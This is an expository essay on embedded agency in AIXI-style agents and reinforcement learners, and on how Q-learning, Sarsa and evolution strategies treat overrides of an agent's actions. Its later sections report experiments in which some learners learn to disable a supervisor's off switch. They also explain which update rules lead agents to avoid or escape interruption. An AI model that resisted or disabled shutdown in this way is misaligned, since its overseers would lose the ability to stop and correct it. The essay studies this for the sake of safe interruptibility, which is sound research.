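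*Reflective AIXI*, the version of AIXI built on this class, can therefore consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Their main reservation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

At the junction, however, reflective AIXI values Shortcut at 11. In Leike and colleagues' definition, actions are still inputs to the environment, and the value function still takes a maximum at every step. The oracle allows a hypothesis to contain the agent but does not change AIXI's other two assumptions.

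The oracle also changes how the agent can represent death. When a program might never print its next symbol, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1. Hypotheses in which percepts stop therefore become ones in which they continue, and missing probability can no longer represent death. The class includes worlds where the agent enters a state it can't leave and every reward is 0, so the agent can still represent death that way.

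A grain of truth also doesn't ensure good decisions. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but if each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own habit, neither will change. Agents that use Thompson sampling pick a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and act on it for a while. This random choice makes them explore, so they do converge to near-best replies to one another.

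*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. All the players in these results consult the same oracle, which in effect selects one consistent set of expectations about each other, and real agents have nothing that does this for them.

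### Self-AIXI and one-step planning

Game-playing systems such as MuZero search for a good move, then train a network to predict the move the search would choose, so that later searches start from a better guess. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues wanted a universal agent that relies on this kind of learning as much as possible and plans as little as possible. That goal, which had little to do with embedded agency, led them to self-prediction.

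Their agent, *Self-AIXI*, keeps two mixtures. One is a mixture over environments, like AIXI's, whose weights w change with the percepts. The other is a mixture over policies the agent might be following, whose weights ω change with the actions. After a history h, the agent values an action a at

Q(h, a) = Σ(π) Σ(ν) ω(π) × w(ν) × Q(h, a; π, ν)

where the last term is the return the agent would get in environment ν by taking a and then following policy π. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. It maximizes over the present action only, and for everything later it uses its prediction of what it will do.

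The history records the executed actions, so the policy mixture learns that Work happens in D one time in ten and in C every time. At the junction, averaging over those predictions gives the true values, 2.9 for Shortcut and 9 for Detour, so Self-AIXI takes Detour. If it were in D, it would still select Work, since at that step it compares 10 with 0, even though it predicts at the junction that Work usually won't happen there. The definition allows both because it maximizes over the present action but averages over predictions of later ones.

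This result depends on the evaluation rule, not on keeping two separate mixtures. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines one-step planning with a single joint mixture built with a reflective oracle. It proves that, with the oracle, the joint mixture and the two separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Given enough experience, an agent that starts with either can learn what an agent with the other would learn. If joint AIXI kept its hypotheses and adopted one-step planning, it would also arrive at 2.9.

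Wyeth gives an example similar to room D. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms radiation flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to "just behave properly". An agent that plans one step ahead doesn't assume it will control its later actions, so it can learn to stay out. But planning one step ahead doesn't help when radiation corrupts the present action. If the radiation always swapped two actions, the agent would select the one it wanted and its body would carry out the other.

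Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, assuming that Self-AIXI's own policy generates the actions in the history. That assumption fails in D, where the override generates most of the actions. Convergence would be undesirable at the junction, where Self-AIXI gets 9 and AIXI gets 2.9. It is desirable only where the Cartesian assumption is true, which, as Wyeth notes, is also where convergence to AIXI is a sensible test.

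The proof also requires that Self-AIXI's policy be in its own policy class. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed one with reflective oracles. The remaining condition, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is a bigger problem. It roughly requires that after an arbitrary action the agent not be much further from the best achievable value than it would be after one of its own. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds apart from some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

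He gives an example in which it fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink, and it would much rather stay put than drown. An agent that assumes its later actions will be the best ones jumps in and swims, but one that predicts its later actions may doubt that it will swim, so it never jumps or finds out that it would have swum.

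The same thing can happen at the junction. Suppose Self-AIXI initially gives itself only a 20 percent chance of choosing Work in room C, and its experience elsewhere doesn't change this estimate. Detour is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. Shortcut gives an immediate reward of 2, so it is worth at least that much whatever the agent thinks about D. The agent takes Shortcut every time, averages 2.9, and never learns that it would always have chosen Work in C. AIXI has no such doubts about C, but only because it has no doubts about its actions in D either. When the evaluation rule uses the agent's predictions about itself, bad weights on those predictions can do as much harm as bad weights on environments.

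Catt and colleagues also compared approximations of the two agents that a computer can run. The Self-AIXI version did better in three of five test environments and equally well in the other two. None of this establishes how either agent would handle an override. (*A Model-Free Universal AI* adds exploration to Self-AIXI and proves an optimality result for the modified agent.)

### Universes that contain the agent

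Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately, using actions only to update its beliefs about its policy and percepts only to update its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that an embedded agent should connect the two. The agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which generates its actions and percepts together. The prior gives each universe a weight, and both actions and percepts update the weights. The resulting mixture gives the agent a *self-model*, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts the percept that follows.

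The mixture has the same form as joint AIXI's, but here the class is large enough to contain the agent. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this either with reflective oracles or with a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not fill in missing probability, so a shortfall can still be interpreted as the end of the universe, including the agent. However, an agent can query it only a limited number of times before each action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future, and all agents that use it must share one prior.

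The value of Shortcut also depends on how the agent plans, and Meulemans and colleagues define several agents that share these beliefs but plan differently. The *embedded best response* replaces the self-model with whatever policy would maximize reward, and they explicitly state that it ignores the self-model. The *one-step planner* maximizes over the present action and uses the self-model after that, like Self-AIXI. A *k-step planner* maximizes over the next k actions before using the self-model.

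In the running example, planning two steps ahead is already too many. A two-step planner maximizes both at the junction and in the room, so in D it takes the maximum of 10 and 0 and never uses the self-model.

| Agent | Gives probabilities to its own actions | Action assumed in room D | Value of Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | the best one | 11 |
| Reflective AIXI | no | the best one | 11 |
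| Joint AIXI | yes | the best one | 11 |
| Embedded best response | yes | the best one | 11 |
| Two-step planner | yes | the best one | 11 |
| One-step planner | yes | the predicted one | 2.9 |
| Self-AIXI | yes | the predicted one | 2.9 |

Three of the agents that get 11 know that Work rarely happens in D, so better beliefs change nothing at the junction unless the evaluation rule uses them. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar general result for priors that treat the agent's policy and its environment as independent, so that the weight of each universe is the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment. In that case, the prior over policies has no effect on an agent that plans with maxima throughout, although it can still affect a k-step planner.

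If the prior links policy and environment, however, beliefs about the agent's own actions can alter its choices even when it plans with maxima. The standard illustration is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.4 to both cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting and 0.1 to each of the mixed outcomes. If it cooperates, its copy cooperates with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, its copy defects with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. With independent beliefs that give each outcome a probability of 0.25, the expected reward would be 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so the agent would defect.

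Predicting its own actions can make a difference to an agent even without a new evaluation rule. This happens when the agent's action is evidence about something else that affects its reward, such as the behaviour of a copy. It makes no difference in room D, because the reward there depends only on the executed action, and supposing that Work is executed already assumes that the override does not happen.

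Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links policy and environment to some degree. A universe whose agents share code has a shorter description than one whose agents all differ, so it starts with more weight. They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour resembles that of others. Such an equilibrium can involve cooperation that standard game theory rules out.

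One of their theorems disproves the conjecture about Self-AIXI. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a Solomonoff prior with which the agent never converges to the best response, even though it has a grain of truth. The construction uses dogmatic beliefs, so like Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI, it depends on a particular choice of prior. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the number of planning steps grow without limit. The agent then converges, but it relies less and less on its self-model as it plans further ahead with maxima. At the junction, it would get 11 once it planned two steps ahead.

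Orseau and Ring had already gone further in 2012 with *space-time embedded intelligence*, a series of definitions that place the agent progressively deeper inside the computation of its universe. In the most extreme one, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and anything that can happen to the rest of the tape can happen to those bits. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Room D supports their objection. If the agent is just some bits, the definition includes the override as one more change to the tape, but it gives no particular rule for how the robot at the junction should value Shortcut.

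### The argument against learning without a model

All the agents that get 2.9 here predict both their percepts and their actions. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents in a world with other learners need to do this, and that model-free learning is not good enough. They object that a model-free learner improves its policy for the data it has already collected, which is reasonable if the future resembles the past. But other agents are learning too, so by the time the policy has adapted to them, they have changed. They add that standard model-free theory treats the policy as separate from the world, even though other agents in that world are predicting that policy.

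This is a good argument about negotiation, or any setting where agents adapt to one another, but it has little bearing on the override in room D. The override occurs with the same probability in every episode, so past returns are a fair guide to future ones. Meulemans and colleagues note that their one-step planner needs only the value of the policy it is following, which is usually much easier to estimate than the value of the best policy. For Shortcut, that value is also the long-run average of the returns that follow it in the record, which an agent can compute without predicting anything.

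## How the update target treats changes to the learner

An agent that averages the returns from Shortcut must wait for each episode to finish, and in a long task the returns vary widely. Most model-free learners therefore revise their estimates after every step, using their current estimates in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet. Those rewards depend on the agent's later actions, so every such learner must assume something about those actions.

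The best-known rules of this kind are Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994. In their simplest form, both use a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action in each state.

### One term of difference

After each step, both rules adjust the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [target − Q(s, a)]

The *update target* is the number the rule moves the estimate towards, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way it moves. If an entry is 4, the target is 10 and α is 0.1, the entry becomes 4.6. If α is 1/n at the nth update of an entry, the entry is the average of all its targets so far.

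The targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × max(b) Q(s′, b)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that just arrived and s′ is the state the agent is now in. Q-learning looks up the highest entry for that state, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa looks up the entry for the agent's next action, a′. (The name Sarsa spells out the five things the rule needs: s, a, r, s′ and a′.) This is the only difference between the two rules, and *Reinforcement Learning* derives Q-learning from Sarsa by making just this substitution.

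Textbooks usually illustrate the difference with an agent that has to cross a grid with a cliff along one side. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. To keep learning, the agent is *ε-greedy*, meaning that it usually takes the action with the highest entry but picks one at random with a small probability ε. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, because its target assumes that the best action will always follow. During training, random steps occasionally take the agent off the cliff. Sarsa's targets include the random steps, so it learns a longer route away from the edge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard explanation that Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, while Sarsa evaluates the exploratory policy that the agent is following. The two methods disagree only while the agent keeps exploring.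 *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) notes that Sarsa's values can converge to the optimal ones only if its choices become greedy in the limit, while Q-learning's can do so however the agent acts.

A random exploratory step is a little like an override, since it replaces the action the agent rates highest with another. But the agent's own program makes the replacement, so it is clear which action a′ is. In room D, the agent's policy selects Work but its body idles nine times in ten, so a′ could be either action. The usual description of Sarsa, that it uses the action "actually taken", suggests Idle, but that description was meant for settings where the agent always takes the action its policy selects.

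### Actions that something else can change

Langlois and Everitt built their model to determine what the familiar algorithms do in such cases. They write P_A(a | π, s) for the function that turns the agent's policy into executed actions. In an ordinary decision process, this is π(a | s), the probability that the policy selects a in state s, but in room D, P_A(Work | π, D) is 0.1 × π(Work | D). The function can also represent random exploration, or a safety constraint that deletes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Because it takes the entire policy as input, it can even represent a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network before letting it act. The learner never observes this function. It submits a policy, then observes the executed action, the reward and the next state.

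Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had studied a narrower case in 2016, in which a person temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay inside, although its designers value the outdoor work more. They wanted a robot that learns as though nobody would interrupt it again, and they proved that Q-learning does this. Their proof allows the probability of interruption to rise towards 1 only gradually, so that the robot can still try everything. Langlois and Everitt's results cover any change to the agent's actions, including changes that depend on the policy.

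### Four objectives and what their solutions optimize

In an ordinary decision process, researchers can define the best policy in several ways. They can look for the policy with the highest total reward, or solve equations that relate the value of each state to the values of the states after it. These definitions all give the same policies, so researchers use whichever is easiest to compute. Langlois and Everitt show that the definitions no longer all give the same policies once executed actions can differ from intended ones.

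The most direct objective is *reward maximization*, which asks for the policy π with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

when π runs in the world as it is, override included. A policy that satisfies this is optimal for that world by definition, and nothing further needs proving. Evolution strategies pursue this objective. They try out many variants of a policy, measure the total reward of each, and base the next variants on the ones that did best. At the junction, such a search would measure a return of 9 for taking Detour and intending to Work, 2.9 for taking Shortcut and intending to Work, 2 for taking Shortcut and idling, and 0 for taking Detour and idling. It would settle on Detour. The method is uncommon because it makes no use of the information about which step earned which reward, and this tends to make the search much harder.

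Q-learning is based on *Bellman optimality*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The action values have to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max(b) Q(s′, b)]

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and E is an average over the states that the action can lead to. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. To see what a solution optimizes, compare this with the same equation for a world that has no override but is otherwise identical. The function P_A does not occur in either one, so the two equations are the same. The ordinary equation has exactly one solution, the optimal action values of the ordinary world, and therefore so does this one. A learner that reaches it has trained entirely in the world with the override and ends up with the best policy for the world without it.

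An agent can learn the values of one world from data collected in another because each table entry is for an executed action. When Work is executed in D, the reward is 10, just as it would be if the arm never jammed, and when Idle is executed, the reward is 0. The override changes how often each action occurs in the data but not what follows it, and a maximum over actions does not depend on how often they occur.

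Sarsa is based on the *policy-value equation*, which uses the next action in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

The policy again must take the action with the highest value. Langlois and Everitt point out that this equation becomes ambiguous when actions can change, because a′ may be the intended action or the executed one.

If a′ is the intended action, P_A again drops out of the equation. The solution gives the values the policy would have without the override. The policy must also be greedy with respect to these values, so no change of action in any state would improve it. The policy improvement theorem implies that such a policy is optimal. The solution is therefore the same as under Bellman optimality, even though the equation contains no maximum over later actions.

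If a′ is the executed action, the values are accurate. For any fixed policy, Q(s, a) is the true expected return when a takes place now and the override operates at every later step. The proof is a substitution. The executed actions themselves follow a policy, the one that P_A returns, and the equation is the ordinary policy-value equation for that policy. (When P_A depends on the policy, there may be no policy that is greedy with respect to its own values, and then this objective has no solution.)

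These accurate values still don't guarantee the best policy, because the learner compares executed actions but can choose only intended ones. Suppose the wires in room C are crossed, so that intending to Work makes the robot idle and intending to idle makes it work. The robot could get the full 9 from Detour by intending to idle. A learner that uses executed actions will correctly rate Work at 10 and Idle at 0, select Work, and idle every time. Its value for Detour is then 0, which is the true value for a robot that makes this mistake, so it takes Shortcut and averages 2.9. It allows for the fault in C when deciding where to go, but can't correct for it once there. Self-AIXI's one-step planning likewise combines an accurate forecast of later actions with the assumption that the present action is under the agent's control.

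Langlois and Everitt use this to distinguish two ways training can lead an agent to escape a change to its actions. The agent may steer towards states where the change is weaker, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it may choose actions that reduce the change in its current state. Reward maximization can produce both behaviours, while the executed-action objective can produce only the steering. Bellman optimality and the intended-action objective produce neither, which is desirable when a supervisor makes the change but undesirable in the case of the robot's arm.

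### Whether the learners reach these solutions

A learner that works from samples could in principle wander for ever without solving any of these equations. Langlois and Everitt therefore prove a convergence theorem for any rule with a finite table and the target r + γQ(s′, a′), however the rule picks a′. The table converges with probability 1 to the solution of the matching equation under these conditions:

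- the rewards are bounded and the equation has a solution
- the way of picking a′ settles down over time
- for each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

A learning rate of 1/n meets the last condition, since the sum of the rates, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit and the sum of their squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, converges to about 1.64. An entry changes only when the agent executes that entry's action in that entry's state. The rates for every entry can therefore add up to infinity only if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often, which it can't do if one of the actions destroys it. Adding random exploration, the usual remedy, doesn't guarantee this here, because an override can also block the exploratory actions.

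The theorem holds because discounting shrinks errors. Suppose the largest error in the table is 10. A target is a real reward plus γ times a table entry, so with γ = 0.9 its expected error is at most 9. Enough updates bring the largest error down to about 9, then to about 8.1, and so on, while the falling learning rates average out the noise.

With unlimited visits, Q-learning's table converges to the optimal values of the world without the override. Sarsa with intended actions converges to the same values if its exploration also fades away. Langlois and Everitt state a corresponding result for Sarsa with executed actions, which also requires that a solution exists.

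Their proof has a gap in this last case. It assumes that the learner's table and the solution lead to the same next action. This assumption is harmless for Q-learning and for Sarsa with intended actions, because the highest entries of two tables can't be further apart than the tables themselves. It is also harmless for a fixed override like the one in D. But suppose the arm jammed in D only when the agent's policy was to take Detour at the junction. Detour would be worth 9 under either policy. Shortcut would be worth 11 if the policy was to take Shortcut, because the arm would work, but only 2.9 if the policy was to take Detour. Each policy is greedy with respect to its own values, so there are two solutions, which contradicts the theorem's claim that a solution is unique whenever one exists. Executed-action Sarsa could presumably end up at either.

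### The three rules at the junction

None of this applies to the original example, because its override is fixed. The episode ends after the room, so an entry for a room is the average reward that followed the executed action. Every rule arrives at 10 for Work and 0 for Idle in both rooms. The rules differ only in how they update the entry for Shortcut.

| Rule | Target when the arm jams (9 trips in 10) | Target when it works (1 trip in 10) | Value of Shortcut |
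|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Sarsa, intended next action | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Sarsa, executed next action | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 11 | 2.9 |

Detour has a value of 9 under all three methods. Q-learning and Sarsa with intended actions therefore take Shortcut, and Sarsa with executed actions takes Detour.

Like AIXI, Q-learning gets 11 by taking the maximum over the actions available in D. It does this without predicting any percepts, whereas AIXI predicts every one.

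These figures assume that exploration has died out. If the agent keeps exploring with ε = 0.1, choosing between the two actions with equal probability when it explores, it intends to Work 95 percent of the time. Detour's value is then 8.55 under both versions of Sarsa. Shortcut's value is 10.55 with intended actions and about 2.86 with executed actions, so the choices stay the same.

### On-policy and off-policy

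Before 2021, the usual explanation of such differences was that Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. Leike and colleagues gave this explanation when they reported the whisky experiment. Off-policy algorithms learn the policy that would be best if the agent could follow it, while on-policy algorithms adapt to the deficiencies of the policy they have. On this account, a designer who wants a robot that avoids damaging itself should choose an on-policy algorithm.

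Langlois and Everitt's counterexample is Sarsa with intended actions. Like other on-policy methods, it learns about the policy the agent is currently running and never takes a maximum over later actions. Yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy, and takes the same shortcut. Evolution strategies are also on-policy, but their solutions differ from those of both versions of Sarsa. The three on-policy methods therefore give three different results.

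A defender of the old explanation could reply that Sarsa with intended actions is off-policy by a strict standard. In room D, the policy and the override together produce the data, so the rule evaluates one policy using data from another. If that makes the rule off-policy, the old explanation gives the right answer.

This reply is consistent, but it gives up most of what made the explanation useful. To apply it, one must first decide whether the override is part of the policy, and by then the update target already determines what the learner will do. The reply also doesn't explain why only evolution strategies would learn to cope with the crossed wires in room C, since Sarsa with executed actions is also on-policy by the stricter standard. In every case, one can predict the behaviour from which action the learner's objective uses in place of the agent's later actions, and whether the objective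 also accounts for a change to the present action.

### Whisky and off switches

In the 2017 whisky experiment, Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that estimates action values with a small neural network instead of a table, first with its own update and then with Sarsa's. Each step took away 1 point, an episode lasted at most 100 steps, and the agent could see whether it had drunk the whisky. They trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Only the Q-learning version drank the whisky, because its update is calculated as if the agent will walk straight to the gold afterwards, which makes the whisky simply a bonus. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several real steps before using its estimates. With three such steps, the Q-learning agent also quickly learned to leave the whisky alone, so the experimenters reduced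 the number to one to prevent this. The same would happen at the junction, where a target with two real rewards averages 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, whether or not it uses a maximum, because the second reward already reflects what the arm did.

In another test world from the same collection, learning to avoid an override is the wrong result. A robot has to walk through a warehouse corridor, and in one cell there is a 50 percent chance that a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The robot can disable the off switch by making a short detour to a button. Doing so raises its average reward, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. Rainbow left the button alone, provided that it recorded the executed actions. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button.

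Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with learners closer to the theory. Three of them kept tables, and the fourth was UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy designed for noisy measurements. They shrank the whisky world from six cells by three to four by two. On such a small grid a drunk agent would stumble on the gold fairly soon, so they made its random steps lean away from the goal. They also gave the interrupted robot a cell of its own, so that whether it can move depends only on where it is. Langlois and Everitt ran each learner 15 times for 100 million steps. (Their appendix gives smaller figures, 10 runs of 10 million steps.)

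| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Sarsa, intended next action | no | yes |
| Sarsa, executed next action | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

All of this agrees with the theory, whereas the on-policy explanation gets the second row wrong. The evidence for that row is less tidy than the table suggests, because in the off-switch world this learner's average probability of disabling the switch rose again towards the end of training, and individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the likely cause is the learning rate, which they had fixed at 0.1 in that world because a falling rate was too slow. Their explanation is reasonable, since a fixed rate breaks one of the conditions of the convergence theorem, but they did not test it. In a further experiment, where a supervisor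 simulates the agent before deciding whether to intervene, all four learners settled on the policies predicted from their objectives in all 100 runs.

Every learner in the table either drinks the whisky or disables the off switch, so none does what its designers would want in both worlds. A supervisor who holds the robot still and a drink that makes it stagger both cause the executed action to differ from the intended one, and the update target does not distinguish between them. A learner either allows for such differences or doesn't. To get the right behaviour in both worlds, the designer has to make the agent record the intended action in one world and the executed action in the other.

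The theory also assumes that an override changes only the agent's action. This is true of a learner whose policy depends only on the present state, but many practical controllers have a memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended Langlois and Everitt's model to agents that see only part of their situation, and studied a simulated drone that steers through traffic with patchy sensor data. The drone's neural network keeps a running summary of what it has observed. When a pilot or a safety system takes over, the network's commands have no effect, but its summary keeps changing in response to manoeuvres it did not choose. Conrad and colleagues found that after an interruption the summary held less recoverable information about the task, and the drone was more likely to collide once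 it regained control. They then designed three networks that receive information about the interruption. The best of these had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions than the ordinary network, and did no worse on uninterrupted flights. So even if training makes a policy indifferent to overrides, an override can still make the agent worse at its job afterwards, and the choice between Q-learning and Sarsa does not affect how this happens.

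### Six numbers

At the junction, each of the three table-based learners stores six numbers, one for each action in each of the three places. With a learning rate of 1/n, it also has to count its updates. None of the numbers is a probability that the arm will jam or a prediction of which action the robot will take. Someone reading the finished table of Sarsa with executed actions could infer that something was wrong in D, because the table gives 10 for Work there but only 2.9 for the shortcut that leads to it. With a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, those figures are consistent only if Work takes place one time in ten. The learner itself never makes this calculation. Neither it nor Q-learning has any belief about itself. Sarsa with executed actions avoids D, and so protects its arm, because the targets that followed Shortcut were mostly 2, while Q-learning enters D because its targets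 were always 11.

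## Which actions count as the agent's own

When an override occurs, the agent's record could hold either the intended action or the executed one. In every calculation at the junction so far, it has held the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would account for an override if it recorded the intended action instead. The override would then be part of how the world responds to the agent's choice, like a slippery floor, and Q-learning averages over such responses.

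### What the robot writes down

Suppose the robot at the junction uses Q-learning and records the action it intended. When it selects Work in room D, it records Work even if its arm jams. Nine in ten of those records come with a reward of 0 and the tenth with a reward of 10, so the value of Work in D settles at 1. Idle is worth 0. The update rule that gave Shortcut a value of 11 before still uses the highest value in D, but that value is now 1, so Shortcut comes out at 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Detour is worth 9, so the robot takes it.

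Recording intended actions also corrects for the crossed wires in room C, which Sarsa with executed actions could not do. Q-learning with intended actions would learn that selecting Idle in C brings 10 and selecting Work brings 0, so it would select Idle and collect the full 9 from Detour. If the recorded actions are commands, a world with overrides is an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning can find the best policy for it.

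This works only if the override depends on the policy solely through what it does in the present state. The previous section described an arm that jams in D only when the agent's policy is to take Detour at the junction. In that world, selecting Work in D yields 10 under one policy and 1 on average under another, although the state and the command are the same. The same problem arises when a supervisor reads the robot's whole program before deciding whether to let it move. Such an override can't be treated as a fact about how the world responds to a command, however the agent's actions are recorded.

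When an agent can record either the action it intended or the action its body took, the intended action is easier to record. A program always has access to the command it issued, but it needs a sensor, or a report from whoever intervened, to find out what its body did. A robot therefore needs extra equipment to ignore its supervisor, but not to avoid damage. In the off-switch world, a Q-learning agent that records intended actions would learn that the command to walk fails half the time in the supervised cell, which would give it a reason to press the button.

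If a robot has both a faulty arm and a supervisor, its record needs to contain the action it intended when the arm jams and the action it executed when the supervisor steps in. The designer has to specify which to record in each case.

### Recomputing AIXI's past choices

The same choice of record arises for AIXI. Its definition picks out the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines what AIXI does only after histories it could have produced itself. Overrides often produce histories that contain an action AIXI would never have taken, and the definition leaves its behavior after those histories open.

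The usual extension of AIXI takes the executed actions as given, updates on the percepts and chooses the best action from there. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over a video game after watching a friend play badly. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, if an electrode in AIXI's processor makes its body idle, AIXI treats the idling as someone else's mistake and plans to do better.

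Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative, now called hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. It disregards the recorded actions and works out from its percepts what it would have done:

1. It computes the action AIXI would have chosen at the first step.
2. It pairs that action with the first percept in its memory and computes the second action.
3. It continues in this way to the present, which gives a history of AIXI's own choices and the percepts that really came.
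4. It updates its beliefs on this history and chooses its next action.

This gives a definite answer only if AIXI breaks ties consistently. The recomputation takes roughly t times as long at step t, but for a version that accepts nearly optimal actions, it is no harder in the sense of computability theory.

If the agent makes ten trips through D and the arm jams on nine, the executed record contains nine Idles that yielded 0 and one Work that yielded 10, which fits the hypothesis that Work always yields 10. The recomputed record contains ten Works, nine of which yielded 0, so the first jam is enough to refute that hypothesis. After enough trips, AIXI predicts that choosing Work in D yields 10 one time in ten. Its formula then takes the maximum of 1 for Work and 0 for Idle, and Shortcut is worth 2.9.

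An equivalence theorem makes this precise. Let μ be the true environment, which responds to executed actions, and let f(a′ | h, a) be the probability that the body executes a′ when the agent selects a after history h. Folding f into the environment gives a new environment that responds to selected actions:

μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ(a′₁…a′ₜ) μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) × f(a′₁ | a₁) × … × f(a′ₜ | h, aₜ)

The theorem is that hardened AIXI, acting in μ while f overrides it, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting in μ_f without overrides. This holds because both agents choose based on the percepts and AIXI's own choices, so after the same percepts they select the same action. The function f then turns that selection into an executed action with the same probabilities in both cases, and μ responds to it in the same way.

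The two agents therefore have the same expected reward. If f is computable, μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and hardened AIXI learns about overrides as well as AIXI learns about anything else, so it will cope with the crossed wires in C. It also inherits AIXI's weaknesses, including the dogmatic priors that can keep an agent from ever testing a course of action. It has the same limit as Q-learning with intended actions, because f can depend on the history and the selected action but not on what the policy would do elsewhere.

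In room D, a log of commands would work as well as recomputation, because the robot's program is intact and only its arm fails. But if something rewrites the program, the log records the altered program's commands, and the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Recomputation gives what the original program would have chosen, so the alteration shows up as interference by the world. However, something has to run the recomputation correctly, so a damaged agent can learn from the damage only after it has recovered.

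Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, had already defined an agent that checks its record against its own policy, but it responds to mismatches much more crudely. After the first one, this "reality check" agent in effect treats its experience as unreal and repeats one fixed action from then on. They designed the check for a different purpose, to help agents in environments that simulate them and reward them for what they would do in situations that never arise. In an ordinary environment without overrides, no mismatch occurs, and they prove that the check changes nothing. In D, however, the first jam would make the agent repeat its fixed action forever.

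### Learning about the anvil without dropping it

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He argues that dualism is harmless in practice because people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to AIXI, because people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it injure themselves badly whatever they believe about the soul. Engineers could give AIXI a substitute for pain by lowering its reward whenever a sensor registers damage.

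But people can also learn about their brains without relying on pain. When a surgeon's electrode changes what a patient does, the patient can infer that behaviour depends on the brain. Hardened AIXI can make something close to this inference, but AIXI with the clumsy-friend extension can't, so Hutter's optimism is much easier to defend for the hardened version.

The argument for that version supposes that, before giving AIXI powerful actuators, engineers tamper harmlessly with its processor and let it learn about the physical world. Watching its arm through a camera, AIXI finds that the arm does what AIXI chose except when someone interferes with the processor, and that these departures follow the same physical laws as everything else. Hypotheses that combine those laws with a description of the processor therefore gain weight. They imply that a falling anvil would cause permanent interference,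 perhaps with no further reward, so AIXI leaves the anvil alone.

This avoids the main difficulty with learning about death, which is that an agent does no updating after a fatal accident. An agent survives harmless tampering and can learn from it. The argument is much less exact than the theorem, though. It assumes that the prior gives reasonable weight to the right physical laws and that some machine approximates AIXI very well.

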